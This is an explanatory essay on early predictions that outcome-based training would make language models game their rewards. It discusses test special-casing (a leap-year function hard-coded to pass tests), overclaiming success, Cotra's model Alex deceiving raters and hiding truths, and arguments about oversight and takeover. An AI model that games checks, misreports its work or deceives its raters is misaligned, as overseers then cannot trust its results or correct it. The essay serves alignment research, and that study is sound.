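# Predictions before 2024 that outcome-based training would lead language models to game their rewards

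## What is reward hacking, and what would count as having predicted it?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the designers intended. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers and a good mark, but learns nothing.

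In 2022 and 2023, several researchers warned that language models would learn to game their rewards if developers trained them by rewarding results. From 2025 on, developers and outside testers caught models writing code that worked only on the tests and claiming success they had not achieved. Whether the researchers predicted these two behaviours or only similar ones depends a lot on how the training works.

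### How a score shapes a language model

A language model writes text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Developers first set those probabilities by training the model to predict a vast body of existing text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes one or more answers to a task, a person or program scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats many times. In the simplest version, which *ReSyn* (2026) uses with automatically generated tasks, a correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0.

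The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 answers. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, the algorithm computed

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and raised the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ while lowering that of answers with a negative one. (A separate penalty kept the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.) So each answer competes only with the other attempts at the same question. The score depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response kept to a prescribed layout. It did not depend on the quality of the reasoning in between. When an answer scores well, everything in it becomes likelier, including any wrong turn that happened to do no harm.

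Developers adopted the method because it is powerful. Over the training run, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### From boat races to unit tests

Reward hacking appeared long before anyone trained chatbots this way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles through them. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases. In one, designers who wanted a red block stacked on a blue one rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block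 over. In another, a human evaluator watched through a camera and gave the reward, and a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that the hand seemed to be grasping the object.

With chat models, human preferences took the place of the game score. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and had them rank a model's outputs. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs in line with those rankings, and then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

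OpenAI researchers had already measured a weakness of reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained several models against the same reward model, optimizing each one harder than the last, and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimization made the summaries better. With more, people rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually their ratings fell as the predicted score rose.

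The latest stage is reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering and which developers train largely on tasks that a computer can check. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mentioned instances of reward hacking in safety tests. Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a fixed reward if a program confirms its answer and nothing otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason such training became central to the systems of 2024 to 2026.

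Part of the appeal of automatic checks was that they looked harder to cheat. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called checking by fixed rules "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later DeepSeek explained that it had used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them in large training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the absence of a flawed reward model as the method's main advantage. It notes one exception, which is the behaviour at issue here. A model may find solutions that pass the check without being correct, for instance where the test cases are weak. This behaviour may be receding, since Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

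### Rewarding the result or the steps

Suppose a model is given a school math problem in which a shop has 12 pens, sells a third of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon, and the model must find how many remain. The shop sells 4 in the morning, leaving 8, and half of those in the afternoon, leaving 4. If the model writes "a third of 12 is 4, so 4 remain," its answer is right but its reasoning is wrong, because it treats the number of pens sold in the morning as the number remaining and ignores the afternoon sales.

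Outcome-based training rewards a model only for its final result, such as a correct answer or passing tests. Both solutions end in 4, so both earn full reward. Process-based training rewards each step according to whether it looks right to a supervisor. The supervisor accepts "a third of 12 is 4" but rejects "so 4 remain", and the second solution therefore earns less reward.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school problems of this kind, and several terms come from their set-up. Among solutions with a correct final answer, trace error is the share that contain at least one wrong step. They reported it separately from wrong answers because an answer key can be used to filter out wrong answers, but not bad reasoning that reaches a right one. They also built an outcome-supervised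 reward model, which learns from final answers alone, and a process-supervised one, which learns from people's judgements of single steps. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect.

Training on human preferences is usually outcome-based too. In OpenAI's summarising experiments, the reward model scored whole summaries and gave no reward for intermediate steps. "Outcome-based" therefore covers two different situations, one where a person's impression determines the score and one where a program does.

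### A leap-year function

Suppose that the task is to write a function that returns true for leap years and false for other years. A year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. Three tests decide the reward: 2000 (true), 1900 (false) and 2023 (false). The model submits this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2000
```

The program passes all three tests but fails on 2024 and every other leap year except 2000. This is test special-casing, which means writing code that passes the tests used for grading without solving the general problem. Taucher (2025), in a post on a programmers' forum, quotes a similar definition from Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model). That definition mentions both hard-coding the expected values and writing solutions that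 are not general enough.

Suppose the model writes 16 versions of the program, of which four apply the real rule, three compare the year with 2000, and nine fail a test. The seven that pass score 1 and the other nine score 0. Under DeepSeek's formula, every passing version gets an $A$ of about 1.1, so training reinforces the three shortcuts exactly as much as the four correct programs. It reinforces a shortcut more strongly when correct solutions are rarer. If the task is so hard that no version solves it and only one passes, by special-casing, that version gets an $A$ of nearly 4.

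A fourth test, for 2024, would catch this program but miss one that returned true only for 2000 and 2024. DeepSeek had a model generate candidate tests for thousands of competition problems, then discarded the invalid tests and selected sets that exposed faulty submissions. This makes special-casing harder to get away with, but no finite set of tests can rule it out by itself.

Something very close to the leap-year case has happened in practice. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for the rule that separates them. A proper answer would be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that looked only at the given examples passed the list. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer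 again. A real rule survives the renaming, while a list of old names does not. (The year 2024 does the same job for the leap-year function.)

They also trained two otherwise identical models, one with the weak checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. Only the model with the weak checker gradually switched to listing. This is good evidence that the reward caused the shortcut, at least for this kind of logic puzzle.

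If the model submits its leap-year function with a message saying that the function handles every case, the model is overclaiming, which means reporting more success, checking or work than it has achieved. This is a separate failure from the code. The three tests check only the function, so in this example the reward neither encourages nor discourages the false claim. If a human rater scored the whole reply and was pleased to hear that everything worked, the false claim would increase the reward. An argument that models will special-case tests is therefore not automatically an argument that they will overclaim.

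### What to ask of an early warning

"AI systems will game their rewards" was hardly a prediction by 2022. Krakovna and colleagues had their 60 cases two years earlier, and they expected the problem to get harder as systems became more capable. A later warning earns credit for what it added to that. Six questions bring this out:

1. Which training causes the gaming?
2. What does the behaviour look like?
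3. Who or what does it fool?
4. What ability does the model need?
5. When does it happen?
6. What would prevent it?

A text may describe the behaviour well but get the cause wrong, or name the right kind of training but expect the model to fool the wrong party. Who or what is fooled matters because more careful human raters are a sensible remedy for a robot hand that positions itself to look successful on camera, but they would not fix three weak unit tests. Some warnings covered both situations. In 2022, the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote about human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), Cotra's name for training one model by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with human judgements and automated scores as reward.

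The question about ability is the easiest to answer too loosely. Writing `return year == 2000` takes no cunning. A model could hit on it by chance among 16 attempts, and the reward would then reinforce it. Cotra's argument involved much more than chance. It concerned a model with situational awareness, which means the model knows that it is a model in training or testing and knows how it is scored. Such a model could "play the training game", Cotra's phrase for knowingly doing whatever earns reward, including when it goes against what the trainers want. A model can write the same line of code by chance or knowingly, so finding that line confirms a prediction about behaviour but is much weaker evidence about why the model wrote it.

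Most early texts argue only that if developers train on outcomes and models become capable enough, the models will game their rewards. The research nonprofit Ought, for example, wrote in April 2022 that outcome-based systems would "eventually" have an incentive to game their evaluations, but gave no date or probability. A conditional argument like this can be tested once its conditions hold, as they clearly did after the turn to automatically checked tasks in late 2024. The test can show whether the argument was right about the mechanism, but the argument makes no claim about timing. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance that models will special-case tests by the end of 2025 can be judged on timing too. Both kinds of prediction deserve credit, but a conditional argument should not get credit for timing.

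The last question, about prevention, is partly about whether developers would adopt a remedy. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the performance their model lost on some standard language tests after preference training. More broadly, it means the capability lost or the extra cost incurred by choosing a safer training method. A remedy could work perfectly in a small experiment and still go unused because its tax is too high, so anyone whose warning recommends a remedy is also implicitly predicting how high a tax developers will accept.

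Only texts published before 1 January 2024 count as predictions. o1-preview came out more than eight months after that date, so none of these texts could draw on public experience with reasoning models. Experiments from before the cut-off serve instead to show what evidence the people giving the warnings had, or could have had, at the time.

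## Why did Ought, Anthropic and others want to reward the reasoning and not the result?

The fullest early case for process-based training is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote for Ought in April 2022. The post explains the thinking behind Elicit, an AI research assistant that Ought was building. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that the post contained almost no new ideas. Ought gave most of the credit to Paul Christiano, who had worked on learning from human preferences at OpenAI, and to Jonathan Uesato, the first author of DeepMind's comparison of process-based and outcome-based feedback, published later that year.

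### Telescopes, iron supplements and business advice

Ought used "process-based" to describe whole systems as well as a way of giving rewards. In a process-based system, people break the task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part, whereas training an outcome-based system adjusts everything together to improve the final result.

A system is not process-based just because its parts have sensible names. DeepMind's MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, has one component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training tunes all the components together for higher reward, so this one need not represent the game in a way a person would recognize.

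People often trust a process when they cannot test the result beforehand. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Programmers trust an algorithm because they can reason about what each line does. (By that standard the leap-year function that returns `year == 2000` fails at a glance, even though it passes all three tests.)

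Ought's main example was a review of scientific papers. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. They first specify what kind of iron they mean, what benefits they hope for, and how they will decide. Then they search for papers and check whether each one studied people like them, is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They discard any paper that fails a check and summarize the rest. If no papers are left, they relax the question and search again.

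Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this was "far from a great process". They thought the hard part was splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, so that people can demonstrate or judge each one. A designer could split the tasks in advance, or the system could split them as it worked.

Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between pure outcome-based and pure process-based training. If developers train an AI that advises a company purely on business returns, it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. If they train it purely on process, it learns to recommend what a careful supervisor using AI tools would approve of beforehand. In between, the supervisor might narrow the choice to a few options, and the system would pick the one that a black-box model forecasts will have the best long-term results. Ought also put WebGPT, OpenAI's system for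 answering questions with web searches, in the middle, because it worked in recognizable steps but learned which searches to make from ratings of its final answers.

### Two reasons to supervise the steps

Apart from the risk of cheating, Ought argued that some important tasks produce no results that a developer could train on, or produce them far too late. The post mentions AI policy, personal planning, AI alignment research and forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines. Results come quickly and easily for keeping people watching videos, persuading them in a short conversation or designing a toxic molecule. If developers only know how to train on results, AI will get better at persuasion and toxic chemistry well before it gets better at policy.

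This is a good argument for giving feedback on steps in tasks without results, but it does not show that such feedback helps when results are available. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible behaviours, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than reinforcement learning from steps. Code with tests has results, so Ought's capability argument gave the developers of coding models little reason to pay people to judge every step.

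The post's prediction is in its safety argument. Designers can't write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they use a stand-in that doesn't fully separate what seems good from what is good. As systems get smarter, more and more of their effort goes into getting a high evaluation. If the easiest way to get one is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, sooner or later a system will do it. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that this could end in AI taking over. They hoped to avoid it by building systems from components whose roles people understand and that people have reason to expect will fill those roles well.

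They gave this argument the heading "Supervising process is safety by construction", which seems too strong. A supervisor's approval of a step is also a kind of score, and a model could learn to write steps that only look right. Ought's partial answer was to limit the hidden computation inside any one component, which leaves less room for a model to have information that its supervisors lack.

### What Ought predicted

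The post makes at least five claims that later events could bear out or refute:

1. AI systems trained on outcomes will eventually game their evaluations.
2. The systems of 2022 were not yet good at this.
3. End-to-end optimization tends to win, because it almost always gives a better score on any single metric.
4. DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process.
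5. If early advanced systems cause trouble, it will probably be clear that supervising process is better, and people will probably switch to it for the most important and high-stakes uses, provided that it is a realistic option by then.

The only timescale in the post is for the move to an economy run largely by AI, not for gaming. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that move could take two decades or five. Their examples of gaming are also on the scale of an economy, and nothing in the post resembles a model that writes a bad function to pass three tests.

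Whether systems were "not yet good" at gaming in 2022 depends on what "good" means. In most cases known by then, a system had found a flaw by chance and training had reinforced it. Ought presumably meant that systems were not yet clever enough to look for flaws.

The claim about end-to-end optimization has held up very well. Stuhlmüller and Byun based it on the history of image recognition and language processing, where end-to-end training replaced hand-structured systems. They also saw a "research aesthetic" at DeepMind and OpenAI that favoured outcome-based methods even where they worked worse. Still, they thought either approach could prevail, and that impressive results from process-based feedback could change research tastes. The large training runs from late 2024, which used automatically checked answers, followed the historical pattern.

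They had hoped that process-based systems could resist this pull toward outcomes. In their sketch, one part of the system proposes a change and gives reasons for it, and another part rejects the change if it would improve overall results but make some component's role unclear. They conceded that the pull looked much broader than this check on it. A commenter on Ought's post asked why anyone maintaining such a system would include the rule at all, given the pressure on them to optimize for the final metric. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the rule works only if the people maintaining the system choose to keep it.

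The commenter thought that systems made of separate parts might prevail simply because they cost less. A company building a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network and share the cost of training them with many other users. The system would still have separate parts, but developers might train each one on outcomes.

The claim that people would switch is the boldest of the five because it is about how companies will behave. A company whose models game their tests has other options, most obviously writing better tests.

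In a comment on the post, Ivan Vendrov doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they get more complicated. He argued that if you know a system was optimized for a particular outcome in a particular environment, you can probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail badly on inputs that an adversary picks, but he thought it was probably easier to generate such inputs automatically for the trained system, and so to guard against them. He therefore found it plausible that people should spend their limited time on specifying the outcome better.

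The leap-year example partly supports Vendrov, because anyone who knows the three tests can guess the shortcut. DeepSeek's work on tests that expose faulty programs is the kind of investment Vendrov recommended. But predicting the shortcut requires noticing that the tests are weak, and someone who notices will usually fix them, which leaves the shortcuts that nobody foresaw. Vendrov's comparison is also with complicated systems made of many modules, so it is a weaker argument against a supervisor who just reads a model's reasoning and marks the bad steps.

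### Karnofsky: learn nothing from the consequences

Four months after Ought's post, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, described a version of process-based training that doesn't need understandable components. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company, Magma, that is within a year of building AI powerful enough to transform the world, using what Cotra called HFDT. Process-based training is one of many measures he says Magma could take, and he lists it under "limited AI systems", meaning systems that are less useful than the best ones but also less dangerous.

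Under this scheme, Magma asks the model for a plan to achieve something. People read the plan and reward the model if the plan makes sense to them, without waiting to see whether it works.

Rewarding the reasoning is meant to avoid rewarding a model for things it did in the world without anyone noticing. In one of Karnofsky's examples, an AI writes code that seems to work but also corrupts the development environment, so that the code appears to perform better than it does. If this raises the score, training reinforces looking for exploits that supervisors will miss. If the model's plan is scored before anything runs, corrupting the environment can't raise its reward. The model could still try to fool the person who reads the plan, but Karnofsky thought that the review would be much simpler to protect than everything that happens afterwards.

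In another of the essay's examples, Magma asks an AI for a solar panel that is more than twice as cost-efficient as the best available. The AI could hand over obscure software and step-by-step instructions for factory workers, and when people ask why they should trust it, reply that its instructions have worked before. Or it could explain the engineering so well that a human team could work out the rest. If Magma rewards the AI only for results, it has no reason to expect that explanation.

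A model that acts as well as plans needs a more elaborate procedure. Karnofsky described one in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*. The model thinks about what to do next, does it, and repeats. Usually the model takes the step and isn't trained on the result. With some probability $p$, an auditor stops the model before the step and has it generate a few alternatives. The auditor examines the reasoning and rates the options by how good they seem, without knowing how any of them would turn out. Only these ratings are used to train the model. The model has many chances to misbehave, but training never rewards it for the results.

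Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, explained how much Karnofsky's proposal differed from Ought's idea, after at first confusing the two. If a model thinks for five hours in a way that nobody can inspect and then proposes to send an email, it has done exactly the kind of hidden thinking that Ought wanted to limit. Karnofsky's proposal, as Byrnes came to understand it, allows those five hours as long as the model has no internet access and no contact with people during them.

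The condition about internet access came from a counterexample. Byrnes imagined asking an AI to help develop a cheaper lidar unit, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. While preparing its first proposal, the AI hacks into a website and reads a paid textbook on cutting manufacturing costs. This improves the proposal and the auditor likes it, so training rewards the hacking. Karnofsky replied that one could restrict how the AI generates the alternatives for an audit, for instance by not letting it use a browser. Byrnes concluded that the training proposal depended mainly on isolating the model while it thinks and on having each audit train only the thinking since the last completed step.

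Byrnes had also suspected that the word "process" was misleading. Each printed step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody sees, so calling the method process-based struck him as "almost a shell game". If a person sits on a couch for an hour and then writes down a plan, it is unclear whether that counts as one step or thousands. Karnofsky's version avoids this objection because it requires only that the supervisor judge each proposal before anyone carries it out, however the steps are counted.

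The rule would drastically change how a coding model is trained. The model could perhaps run tests in isolation while it worked, but it could not be rewarded for passing them. Ought was less strict, and thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based with a little outcome-based optimization.

Byrnes agreed that Karnofsky's rule would solve its intended problem, in which an AI does something slightly bad, nobody notices, its score goes up, and training makes the behaviour more frequent and more skilful. Special-casing can spread in the same way. Byrnes expected the audits to teach models to make their proposals look better than they were, but he considered this a lesser danger. He also thought that an AI could still acquire harmful goals of its own, and that the rule would do little about that.

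### A price that would rise

Byrnes's main complaint was the alignment tax. In 2023 he thought the tax might be zero or even negative, because the AIs of the time weren't very good at working things out and learning from their mistakes. (OpenAI reported a negative tax for mathematics problems that same year.) But he expected the tax to become "super high" as AI came close to being able to transform the world, and perhaps infinite, meaning that an AI trained this way could do nothing significant.

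The argument starts from the strange motives of such an AI, which cares only how its next step would look to an auditor, not whether the project succeeds. Byrnes compared it to an employee who believes, every time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press "Send" and that their boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. Even a lazy or selfish employee expects to see the boss next week, and so cares a little about what happens after the email goes out.

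So only the auditor cares whether the project succeeds, and the auditor usually knows less about it than the AI does. Suppose that an AI is designing an airplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design so far. To train the AI to ask it, the auditor must not only see that the question is reasonable but also pick it out from a thousand or a million similar questions that wouldn't help the project. Byrnes thought the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

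Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. For example, the AI might say it is unsure about a laser safety rule and propose buying the official standard for $225. The purchase is worth the money only if the AI is really unsure, and the auditor can't see whether it is. The AI may already know the answer and propose the purchase because careful-sounding proposals score well.

Process-based training would also lose actions that work for reasons people can't follow. Byrnes's example was move 37, a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Commentators said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing the way AlphaGo did. AlphaGo's designers could reward a baffling move because they could see who won the game. A supervisor who rated each move by how sensible it looked would have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

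Byrnes was mostly thinking of a different kind of AI from today's, which may limit how much credit this deserves as a prediction. He assumed that future systems would learn through reinforcement throughout, loosely like the human brain, and he warned that his conclusions might not carry over to language models. He also worried that his complaints had good answers he had not tried hard enough to find. His examples are long projects like designing an airplane, where the problem is that auditors lack context. For a programming exercise with tests, rewarding the reasoning has a much simpler drawback, because the developer gives up a cheap automatic check and has to pay for judgement instead.

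Byrnes's examples turned out to be less important than his assumption that developers would eventually switch to methods in which reinforcement learning is much more central than it was in the language models of 2023. In the exchange with Karnofsky, he said that Karnofsky seemed to hope for transformative AI that learned mostly by predicting text. Byrnes was unhappy about the switch he expected, because he thought it would make safety harder. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

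### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, lists "process-oriented learning" among six research directions. It compares outcome-based training to trying new strategies until one succeeds, and process-based training to learning from an expert coach. Success may hardly matter in practice sessions with the coach, because the aim is to improve the learner's method.

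Anthropic expected three benefits from rewarding the reasoning. Human experts would continue to understand the steps AI systems follow, because the systems would have to justify those steps to people. Systems would earn no reward for succeeding in "inscrutable or pernicious ways". They also should not learn to deceive or acquire resources as a means to an end, because people or their proxies would give negative feedback whenever they saw such behavior.

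Anthropic wrote that limiting training to process-oriented learning might be "the simplest way to ameliorate a host of ...". It believed that this might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems, up to and somewhat beyond human-level abilities.

Anthropic said in this passage that the approach addressed many safety concerns "at least on a conceptual level", but it cited no experiment there. Whether the approach helps against deception depends on a supervisor recognizing deception when it appears in a step, which is much of the difficulty. Anthropic did say that it wanted to find the method's limitations and to learn what goes wrong when developers mix it with outcome-based training. It did not promise to stop training on outcomes.

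One phrase in the passage comes close to describing test special-casing. Anthropic wrote that an outcome-trained agent will "(ideally) converge on some low-cost strategy" for achieving the desired result. Returning true only for the year 2000 fits that description well. But the passage does not mention code or tests, and the word "ideally" suggests that Anthropic was describing efficient learning there, not cheating.

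### How many people believed it?

Two years later, people who had been involved disagreed about how widely the field had shared this view. The disagreement arose in a forum discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a paper about overseeing AI systems by reading their written reasoning. One participant recalled that "a couple of years ago" the safety community had agreed that process-based reinforcement learning should come first, and quoted as evidence Anthropic's statement and the DeepMind and OpenAI papers that compared the two methods.

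The participant thought that the view had lost support mainly because outcome-based training worked better. Such training had also not yet produced the opaque reasoning that people feared. It was causing plenty of reward hacking, but the hacking was usually visible in the model's chain of thought, as long as developers did not train the model to make that reasoning look good. The participant concluded gloomily that developers will probably cross a safety line when doing so improves capabilities and poses no immediate danger.

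Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who signed the paper, remembered things differently. He estimated that perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees had favoured process-based training for safety reasons. He did not know what had happened inside Anthropic, but would have been surprised if the idea had been central there. Many people at OpenAI had explicitly preferred outcome-based training, also for safety reasons. If developers reward reasoning steps for how they look, a model may learn to write reasoning that pleases the supervisor, regardless of how it reached its answer. The written reasoning is then less useful for catching bad behaviour. Shah recalled arguing about this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI.

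Another participant sided with Shah. Some safety researchers had tried to hold the line, this person wrote, but most had not.

These are memories, and Shah's figure is a guess about colleagues' opinions. Still, Shah's account fits the evidence from the time better. The documents that the first participant quoted show what a few authors and one company were willing to publish, and people who favour an idea are the most likely to write about it. Ought had good reason to overstate how much support it had, yet it wrote in 2022 that DeepMind and OpenAI leaned toward rewarding outcomes. Rewarding reasoning was therefore a minority position with some prominent backers, and some people rejected it because they wanted to be able to read a model's honest reasoning.

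Shah still supported process-based training in 2025, but for a narrower purpose than the word "consensus" suggests: training models on long, fuzzy tasks, where success is hard to define. He did not think he would ever have advised against outcome-based training on short tasks with verifiable rewards, and a programming exercise with unit tests is one such task.

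## What did Ajeya Cotra argue in 2022 that training on many tasks would teach a model?

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures*. It considered what would happen if an imaginary company, Magma, applied the training methods of the day to many more and much harder tasks and took only the obvious precautions. Cotra argued that the model would learn to do whatever earns reward, including deceiving the people who give the reward. She thought that models like this would more likely than not end up taking control from humanity. Karnofsky borrowed Magma for his own essay a month later.

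Ought had said in a few sentences that outcome-trained systems would game their evaluations. Cotra described in detail the training, the rewards and the opportunities to game them, which makes it much easier to see where the argument might fail. Jonathan Uesato, whose comparison of process-based and outcome-based feedback appeared later in 2022, brainstormed an early outline with her.

### Three assumptions and a model called Alex

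The conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. **Racing forward.** AI companies keep trying to train the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before the models could defeat all of humanity if they were so inclined.
2. **HFDT scales far.** Human feedback on diverse tasks, applied to larger models and harder tasks, eventually produces models that can advance science and technology by themselves.
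3. **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only basic measures against a takeover.

Cotra found the second assumption plausible enough to explore, but she did not claim that the other two were true. She wanted to know what would happen without special precautions so that people could discuss which ones to take.

In the story, Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex receives a picture of the screen and produces keystrokes. It first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at the computer, perhaps from recordings of Magma employees' screens and keyboards. Finally, Magma trains it by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Each attempt at a task is an "episode", and training pushes Alex to collect as much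 reward as possible before the episode ends.

Developers had already trained leading models with prediction, imitation, human feedback and automated rewards, so Cotra called the combination "baseline" HFDT. She thought a team with enough computing power, and enough money to pay people to write and grade tasks, could plausibly start training something like Alex right away.

### What Alex is rewarded for

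Cotra gave five examples of tasks and possible rewards:

| Task | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Hard mathematics puzzles | How close the answer is to correct, in the judgement of people, and how quickly Alex finds it |
| Games such as chess, Go and poker | The score, the chance of winning, and whether experts find the play sensible; winning by cheating may earn much less than losing honestly |
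| Writing software | How efficiently the code runs, whether an interpreter, compiler or human reviewer catches bugs, and how good the style is |
| Answering questions | Whether people believe that the answer is truthful and helpful |
| Business advice | How promising the ideas sound, and how well things go when people act on them |

The software example is the closest to the training that developers later used for coding models, though Cotra's list does not mention unit tests. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run, and an interpreter runs it directly. Both can expose errors, but neither checks whether the program does what it was meant to do. The leap-year function that returns `year == 2000` would produce no errors in either and would run very efficiently, so only the human reviewer might object to it.

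Cotra did expect automated scores to matter. Human raters might defer to them entirely, as with the score in a game, much as a boss may rely heavily on sales figures to judge an employee. In a footnote, she wrote that powerful models would probably learn from a mixture of human feedback and automated signals, such as whether code compiles. She concentrated on human feedback, and her examples are mostly about fooling people, because that was where researchers disagreed. Many already accepted that fully automated rewards carried a high risk of misalignment, but most of them were optimistic about human feedback. Cotra agreed that human feedback was better than automated rewards but argued that it was still highly dangerous.

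### Why honesty earns less

Cotra assumed that Alex understands the world well and can make creative plans. She argued that it would also have a lot of situational awareness. Magma would want Alex to be good at machine-learning research, which includes writing automated rewards and building the web pages where raters enter their scores. Alex could read about its own design. Raters would teach it that it was a model in training, because an assistant that knows this is more useful. Cotra compared Alex to a literature student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marking. GPT-3 had little situational awareness. It could say that OpenAI had trained it, but it couldn't consistently predict text describing its own design and training.

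Human raters make systematic mistakes, and a model that knows about them can exploit them to get more reward. When raters are wrong about a fact and Alex knows better, the true answer scores lower than the one they expect. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the discovery.

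Most of her other examples are less dramatic. Alex could try to seem more hardworking, more thoughtful or more in line with a rater's political views. It could make Magma's supply chain noticeably more efficient from day to day while leaving it more exposed, without people noticing, to a rare but costly breakdown. Cotra's table of ways Alex could earn reward in the laboratory includes "manipulating humans into thinking it did a better job than it really did".

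A small calculation with invented numbers shows why even rare openings matter. Suppose that gaming and honesty earn the same in 98 of every 100 episodes, and that gaming earns 1 extra unit in the other two. The average advantage of gaming is

$$\frac{2}{100} \times 1 = 0.02 \text{ units per episode.}$$

If Magma closes one of the two openings, gaming's advantage over honesty falls to 0.01. It reaches zero only if Magma closes both. Even then, honesty and gaming would earn the same reward, so training would not favor honesty. Cotra thought Alex would probably play the training game even with equal rewards, but she did not defend this view.

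She also thought that openings would be much more common than two in 100. When a reader asked why in the comments on *Without specific countermeasures*, she replied that in basically every complex episode, a model could do a little better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright.

An advantage of 0.02 can still shape a model under the formula DeepSeek later used, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. Suppose that in one of the two episodes with an opening, four of 16 answers game the rater and earn 1 unit more than the 12 honest ones. The four get an $A$ of about 1.7 and the honest ones about −0.6. These values would be the same if such episodes were one in a thousand, although the model would learn more slowly because it would encounter them less often. The other 98 episodes don't discourage gaming, because it earns no less there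 than honesty does.

From this, the model might learn to game one particular kind of task, or it might learn to look for ways to game every task. Cotra expected a model as capable as Alex to look for them in every task, since that would get the most reward overall. Her argument depends heavily on this step, and the calculation doesn't establish it.

### Better raters, traps and penalties

Cotra discussed simple safety measures that a company might try, mostly in the post's *Appendices*. She expected them to work well on everyday problems such as prejudiced speech or erratically deleting a codebase. She thought that eventually no safety test Magma could devise would show Alex behaving deceitfully. But each measure would change which behaviour earns the most reward, and Alex would still be looking for that behaviour.

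Magma could also try using better raters. It could have Alex talk to people who think the Earth is flat, while people who know better rate its honesty. It could then repeat this with better and better informed raters, hoping Alex would learn always to be honest in case the next rater knows more. Cotra replied that Alex would realize Magma can't keep finding wiser raters, and could just try to please the best ones available. Even if the Church had used only its brightest scholars as raters, Alex would still have had a reason not to say that the Earth orbits the Sun.

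Magma could demand that Alex prove or demonstrate what it says. Cotra made an exception here because she thought this would probably work well in areas like mathematics and physics, "where arguments and demonstrations are unusually cheap and decisive". She expected it to work much less well in economics, policy or parts of biology, where raters have to weigh looser arguments and the most persuasive one may be wrong.

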